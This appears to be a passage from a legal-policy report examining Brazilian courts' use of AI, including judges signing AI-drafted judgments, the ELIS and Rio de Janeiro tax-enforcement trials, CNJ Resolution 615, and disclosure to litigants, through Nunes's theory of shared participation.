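The same research also gives a reason to use AI to correct judges. The Spanish proceduralist Jordi Nieva Fenoll, whom Nunes cites, remarks that machines do not tire, lose concentration or get bored. In the master's dissertation *É necessário utilizar a inteligência artificial para mitigar heurísticas e vieses cognitivos*, Fritz (2021) examines whether Brazil's courts need AI to reduce discriminatory decisions. Nunes was on the dissertation's examining board. Nunes also expects data analysis to make it fairly easy to measure how consistently a court or a judge applies precedent. If such an analysis showed a judge that similar claimants had received very different awards, the judge would have something specific to reconsider.

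This kind of correction fits shared participation if the parties can see the analysis and dispute it. They might show that the cases differed in a way the software missed. A machine that adjusted the award without telling them would replace one hidden influence with another. Consistency also doesn't guarantee fairness, since a court can be consistently unfair to the same people.

The comparison with human judges still weakens the reconstructed argument. Someone has to decide the case, so a court cannot reject every decision-maker whose workings are partly hidden. It has to ask which one gives the parties better assurance, and the answer may change as systems improve. In favour of judges, appeals can catch some of their individual errors because another judge brings different habits of mind to the case. If the trial court and the appeal court both relied on the same model, the appeal court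 might miss the trial court's errors. Using different systems could reduce this risk, though models trained on much the same judgments may share their faults.

A separate defence of human judges is based on responsibility. Cardoso calls a judgment an act of power for which the judge is personally responsible. Doneda concludes that human intervention in automated decisions can, in certain cases, be an ethical requirement in itself, not only a way to improve the results. Shared participation also supports this defence, because it is hard to see how a program could take a share of the responsibility. The defence would apply even if every step the machine took were visible. But anyone who uses it must explain why the court that chose the machine could not be responsible, as a public body is when it uses any other equipment.

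Nunes's objection to opacity therefore supports a conditional rule that a machine may not decide a case while the parties have no good way to tell whether their arguments could affect the result. A permanent ban would have to rest on the argument from responsibility or a similar one.

### The judge who signs a draft

A Brazilian judge is more likely to sign a machine's draft than to let a machine issue the judgment. Luengo and Santos, in *O juiz de carne e osso*, divide judging into three activities: analysing the evidence, reaching a conviction and making the decision, and writing the judgment. They consider forming the decision the most sensitive. Under this division, a judge who has reached a decision and asks a program to word it has delegated only the writing.

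This division can break down when a judge reads a finished draft before the arguments, because the judge then starts with a conclusion already in mind. Psychologists call the influence of a first figure or proposal anchoring, and Nunes studied this family of effects with Lud and Pedron. A related danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough, even when other information contradicts it.

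CNJ rules require human supervision, but Cardoso warns that a judge may make formal revisions to a generated text without reconstructing its reasoning. The judge is then its author only in form. This could easily happen in the builder's case if the program left the email out of its summary and drafted a dismissal. The dates, the five-year limit and the account of the statute would all be correct, so a judge who checked each sentence would find no error. Only a judge who went back to the builder's filings would see that the email was missing.

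Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who moved to a civil court expecting AI to help with its enormous and repetitive caseload. Corcioli discussed the change openly with the court's staff and organized their work around it. The judge denies that this is blind delegation and says the team always checks everything. The account is credible, but the value of the checks depends largely on what the team compares the draft with, since comparing it with the statute would not have saved the builder.

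Judges have long used drafts written by others. Viana (2021), in *O juiz-robô e o crepúsculo da atividade decisória humana*, sees a decline in the act of deciding, which judges now outsource to advisers and interns as well as to algorithms. If a judge may sign an intern's draft unread, it is hard to object to signing a machine's the same way. Under Nunes's theory both are wrong, because in neither case does the judge form the decision with the parties. But there are practical differences. A judge can ask an adviser why the draft omits the email and get an answer from someone who remembers reading the file, whereas a model may invent a plausible explanation. A program can also produce drafts far faster than a judge can read the files behind them, and a judge with a numerical target will feel pressure to keep up.

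On Nunes's premises, a judge's review of a program's draft is real when the parties' arguments could still lead the judge to a different result. This test is more exact than checking for a signature. To meet it, the judge would normally have to read the main filings before reading the draft, or at least before accepting its conclusion, and be able to explain without the program's help why the losing side's best argument fails. The judge would also need enough time to reject the draft and write another.

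Courts could gather some evidence of this by recording how often judges change a draft's outcome, not just its wording. A low figure might mean either that the judges are careless or that the drafts are good. To tell which, a training school could give judges drafts from closed cases, some with a decisive argument missing, and count how many of the omissions they notice.

The parties can check too, but few know there is anything to check, because only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to CNJ data reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). Article 489 protects the builder whoever wrote the judgment, so the builder can file a motion for clarification about the missing email even without disclosure. Disclosure would help most where the judgment mentions the email and disposes of it in a fluent paragraph, because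 the builder could then ask whether the judge had read it.

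## Which uses of technology the theory accepts, and what Brazilian courts do

Drafting judgments is the use of AI in court that is hardest to reconcile with Nunes's theory. Courts also use software to sort cases, find debtors' assets and help people settle, and Nunes supports much of this. In the 2020 article on the technological shift, Nunes warns against "irrational rejectionism", arguing that if lawyers refuse to study the technology, the market and the best-informed litigants will determine how courts use it.

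### Automating old steps and changing the procedure

The technological shift (*virada tecnológica*) is Nunes's term for technology changing the principles and forms of procedure as well as its speed. It builds on a contrast between automation and transformation drawn by Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology. A court automates when it gives an old step to a machine, such as attaching a petition to the file and sending it to the judge. It transforms procedure when technology lets people resolve a dispute in a way that was not available before.

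Nunes (2022), in *Virada tecnológica no direito processual e etapas do emprego da tecnologia*, adds an earlier stage, virtualisation, in which courts move their paper files onto computers. Even this stage has affected the law of evidence. A computer's log can sometimes prove that something did not happen, for instance that nobody opened a document before a certain date. Lawyers long considered such proof impossible. The Wayback Machine, an online archive of old web pages, lets a party show what a website displayed before its owner changed it.

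Online dispute resolution is Nunes's main example of transformation. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, has handled disputes between neighbours in shared buildings since 2016 and small claims since 2017. A user first answers questions from a program called Solution Explorer, which explains the law and supplies template letters. If the problem continues, the user files a claim and negotiates with the other side online. A human facilitator then tries to help them agree, and if that fails, the tribunal gives a written, reasoned decision, usually without an oral hearing. An ordinary court also decides claims, but it would not normally help people work out whether they have one.

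Brazil has used the technique inside a lawsuit. The telephone company Oi had more than 65,000 creditors when it went through judicial reorganisation, and an online system supervised by those involved in the case produced over 46,000 agreements.

Private platforms worry Nunes more, because the builder is often a party to the disputes. Some Brazilian companies use their past cases to estimate what a consumer would win in court, then program a bot to settle for 30 to 40% of that sum. The consumer usually has no such estimate. Nunes therefore calls it romantic to believe that technology alone will put occasional litigants on an equal footing with frequent ones.

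Nunes accepts court technology on the condition that it respects due process. For online dispute resolution in the courts, this means transparency, informed participation, a way for parties to opt out in specific cases, and a human facilitator when they ask for one. Fairly simple software could meet all these requirements even where a very advanced system would not.

Software can also map repetitive cases. When a Brazilian superior court picks a few appeals to settle a question for all similar lawsuits, it usually does not know how many lawsuits its ruling will affect. Nunes expects AI to find the number by analysing the courts' unstructured data. A party whose case depends on the ruling could then ask the court to choose an appeal with fuller arguments, which would give that party real influence. The map alone would not be enough, since the court in the Soares case passed over class actions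 that were already pending.

The smallest of these changes are "legal design" and "visual law", which use layout, diagrams and timelines to make legal documents easier to follow. The builder whose claim seemed out of time could put the due date, the client's email and the filing date on one line at the top of a petition, where a hurried judge would be less likely to miss the email. The technology helps a party influence the judge without making any part of the decision.

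### Two kinds of efficiency

Arguments for court technology usually appeal to efficiency. The Italian scholar Michele Taruffo distinguished quantitative efficiency, meaning speed and low cost, from qualitative efficiency, meaning sound and well-reasoned decisions. A court that tossed a coin in every case would be very efficient in the first sense but not at all in the second.

Nunes had earlier criticized the CNJ's targets and the superior courts' standard rulings as reforms that pursued the first kind at the expense of the second. Nunes repeated the complaint in a footnote to the 2020 article, quoting an objection from an earlier work to treating citizens as "mere numerical data".

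Nunes accepts that speed matters to the people in a lawsuit, and sees some truth in Susskind's remark that citizens want the results courts produce, not the courts themselves. Some evidence comes from the online marketplace eBay, whose system settled more than 60 million disputes between buyers and sellers in a single year. In 2010, eBay and PayPal compared how much users traded before and after a dispute. Even users who lost traded more afterwards, and the only buyers who traded less were those whose disputes took more than six weeks.

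A court cannot accept some wrong decisions for the sake of speed, as a company seeking more sales reasonably can, because its users mostly have nowhere else to go and its mistakes bind them. Still, the finding shows that delay is itself a harm, which critics of fast justice sometimes forget.

### Two early trials

Nunes describes two trials of technology in tax enforcement, the lawsuits through which governments collect unpaid taxes. The state court of Pernambuco published the figures on its system, ELIS, and Fábio Ribeiro Porto published those on the Rio de Janeiro trial in 2019.

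The Pernambuco court trained ELIS on cases its staff had selected, so that it could sort new suits filed by the city of Recife. In a simulation outside the court's live system, ELIS screened 5,247 cases in three days. It cleared 4,447 to continue, flagged 640 as out of time and found an error in the certificate of debt in 160. These three groups add up to 5,247, but the court also lists 16 cases that belonged to the state rather than the city and 14 with conflicting data, so ELIS probably put some cases in two categories.

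ELIS could also insert draft documents into the file and, if the judge allowed it, sign orders. Nunes does not discuss what should happen next to the 640 cases, but the rule against surprise decisions suggests that the judge should hear Recife before dismissing them. If ELIS drafted the dismissals and the judge signed them, Recife would learn of the problem from the judgments. It might have had a reply in some cases, because a taxpayer who asks to pay in instalments acknowledges the debt, which restarts the time limit.

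ELIS could as easily draft 640 notices that set out the dates and invite the city to respond. The classification would be the same, and the court would keep most of the time savings. The machine would then improve contradictory debate by raising early a question that a busy judge might otherwise notice only while writing the judgment, or not at all.

If some of the 4,447 cases that ELIS cleared were past the legal time limit, the mistake would harm the taxpayers, who are less likely than a city to have a lawyer looking for it. The number of flagged cases does not measure such mistakes.

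The Rio de Janeiro system acted directly on people's property. If a debtor had not paid, agreed to instalments or offered assets, the system looked up the current debt and froze money in the debtor's bank accounts. It transferred what the debtor owed to a court account and released any surplus. If the accounts held too little, it placed restrictions on the debtor's vehicles and searched federal tax records for other assets. Judges reviewed the result of each step.

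The system handled 6,619 cases in just over three days. It found enough money to cover the whole debt in 1,532 of them and part of the debt in 1,157, and it found no money in 3,930. Porto reports an accuracy of 99.95%, or three mistakes, against an average human error rate of 15%. Porto also calls the machine 1,400% faster than a person, but the times given, 25 seconds for the machine and 35 minutes for a person, make it 84 times as fast, or 8,300% faster.

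The accuracy figure measures whether the machine carried out its steps correctly, in the opinion of the judges who checked them, but not whether the debtor owed the tax, had received proper notice of the lawsuit, or needed the frozen money for living expenses. A case therefore counted as a success even if the machine correctly froze the account of someone with a good defence. Porto also considers it a benefit that many debtors paid once they heard about the freezes. Some presumably paid because they owed the money, and others perhaps because a lawyer would have cost more than the tax.

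To assess qualitative efficiency, the court would have to follow the cases further and record how many debtors objected and how many of them won. Porto is enthusiastic about the trial, while Nunes calls it noteworthy. Nunes said in 2022 that courts make sensitive decisions about rights, and that technology should mainly play a supporting role in those decisions.

### The CNJ's rules

The CNJ first regulated AI in 2020, in Resolution 332. Nunes called the resolution's adoption of principles an important but insufficient step, because the principles also had to be put into practice, from the design of a system to the control of its results. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) replaced Resolution 332 and extended the rules to generative AI. Nunes was assessing the 2020 rules. The objections to the 2025 rules in this report apply Nunes's theory but are not Nunes's own.

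Resolution 615 is strict about human review. It bars courts from using systems whose results nobody can review or that leave users wholly dependent on those results. Judges may use language models for support but may not let them decide autonomously, and the judges remain fully responsible for the judgment. A system must give judges and staff access to the premises and method behind its output, and must let the judge change that output.

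The rules on contestability are weaker. The Resolution lists contestability as a principle and defines it as the possibility of questioning and reviewing an AI system's output, but it creates no procedure for a litigant to do this in a pending case. Its specific remedies are collective. When there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, the bar, public prosecutors and certain other bodies may see the impact assessments and ask a national committee to consider an audit.

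The committee includes representatives of the bar, the prosecutors, the public defenders and civil society, who may speak but not vote. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) raised the number of CNJ councillors on the committee from two to three but did not change the voting rule. Under Nunes's theory, lawyers share responsibility for how courts work, and a seat without a vote gives them only a small part of it.

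Resolution 615 also classifies tools by risk. A tool that weighs evidence, or reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, is high-risk and needs an impact assessment and regular audits. A tool that summarises documents is low-risk if a person supervises it. A tool that drafts supporting text on the judge's instructions is also low-risk if the judge supervises the work and decides the final version. A task that prepares for a high-risk one counts as low-risk too.

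This last rule is hard to defend on Nunes's premises. A summary that omits the builder's email may determine the outcome before the judge has weighed any evidence, yet the tool that wrote it is not subject to the stricter controls. In the newspaper column *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), Barboza and Buss (2026) also argue that decisive stages of judging are still not controlled.

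ELIS would be hard to classify. Sorting cases is low-risk, but concluding that a claim is out of time means applying a legal rule to particular facts. Each court assesses the risk of the tools it develops or buys, so a court that wanted to avoid audits could describe the conclusion as sorting. The national committee can correct this by reclassifying the tool.

### How widely the courts use AI

The CNJ surveyed judges and court staff for *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (2024) and found that about half had some experience with generative AI. Its *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) uses answers from 25 state, 22 labour and 4 federal courts, collected between 6 and 18 November 2025. Of these courts, 64.7% had AI in operation. Its *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional*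 (2025) counted 157 projects in 43 courts.

Most respondents to the November survey were IT staff. They know which systems their court runs, but they may not know what a judge does with a private subscription, which Resolution 615 permits when the court offers no suitable tool. The survey is therefore better evidence about official projects than about how judges work. By July 2026, the figure for the judiciary was 94%, compared with 27% for city governments, according to *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026). Part of the rise from 64.7% may reflect a different way of counting, but AI is now a normal part of Brazilian court work.

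The courts' main reason for using AI is that they have tens of millions of cases. Corcioli, the São Paulo judge, told Galf that a civil court has to get through its cases in reasonable time. This argument is serious even on Nunes's terms, because the parties have little influence on a judge who has only ten minutes for their file, whether or not the judge uses AI.

Whether automation serves shared participation depends largely on what courts do with the time it saves. Porto expected judges and staff in Rio to spend it on more complex cases, and if they spent it reading the parties' arguments, automation would serve shared participation well. But a court that has to meet numerical targets may use the time to produce more judgments. The CNJ could reduce that temptation by not raising a court's target when the court adopts a new tool.

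### What the parties learn

Resolution 615 requires courts to tell people, in plain language, when AI is part of a service they receive, except in the text of judgments. A judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it, although the court's internal system must record the use automatically. According to a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges, as reported by Queiroz (2026) in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, judges may use AI at practically every stage of preparing a decision without expressly notifying the parties.

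Motta reported that only 5.5% of judges systematically volunteer that they use AI. The rest may include judges who disclose it occasionally or do not use AI at all. Even if the rate were much higher, the parties would still depend on the judge's goodwill to find out.

Resolution 615 calls for transparency that does not damage the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions, which suggests a reason for letting judges choose whether to disclose their use of AI. A losing party might use the disclosure to attack a judgment that the judge had checked carefully, and the court would have to spend time on the complaint. This is a real drawback, but on Nunes's theory a judgment's legitimacy comes from the parties' participation, so not telling them how the judge prepared it is a poor way to protect its credibility.

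Secrecy can also produce surprise decisions. Using a drafting tool is not itself a ground of decision, so article 10 of the 2015 Code probably does not require judges to disclose it. But the material a tool supplies can become one. Resolution 615 allows judges to receive AI reports on relevant precedents and on patterns in past rulings. If such a report shows that a court usually awards 5,000 reais for a certain injury, and the judge adopts that figure without disclosing its source, the claimant has no chance to argue that the earlier injuries were less serious.

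The internal record could help a party find out what happened. Nunes quotes a description of digital logs as the eyewitnesses of disputes in the digital world. But Resolution 615 has the courts keep these records for statistics, monitoring and possible audits, and gives litigants no express right to see them. Legislation could create that right, and the resolution expressly leaves room for other laws. The Senate passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

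Courts could more usefully send both sides any case summary that a program writes for the judge and give them a few days to correct it. They could do this without waiting for a statute. The builder would see at once that the email was missing, and the client could object if the summary overstated what the email admitted. The judge would then start from an account that both sides had been able to check, though this would require one more order and a short wait.
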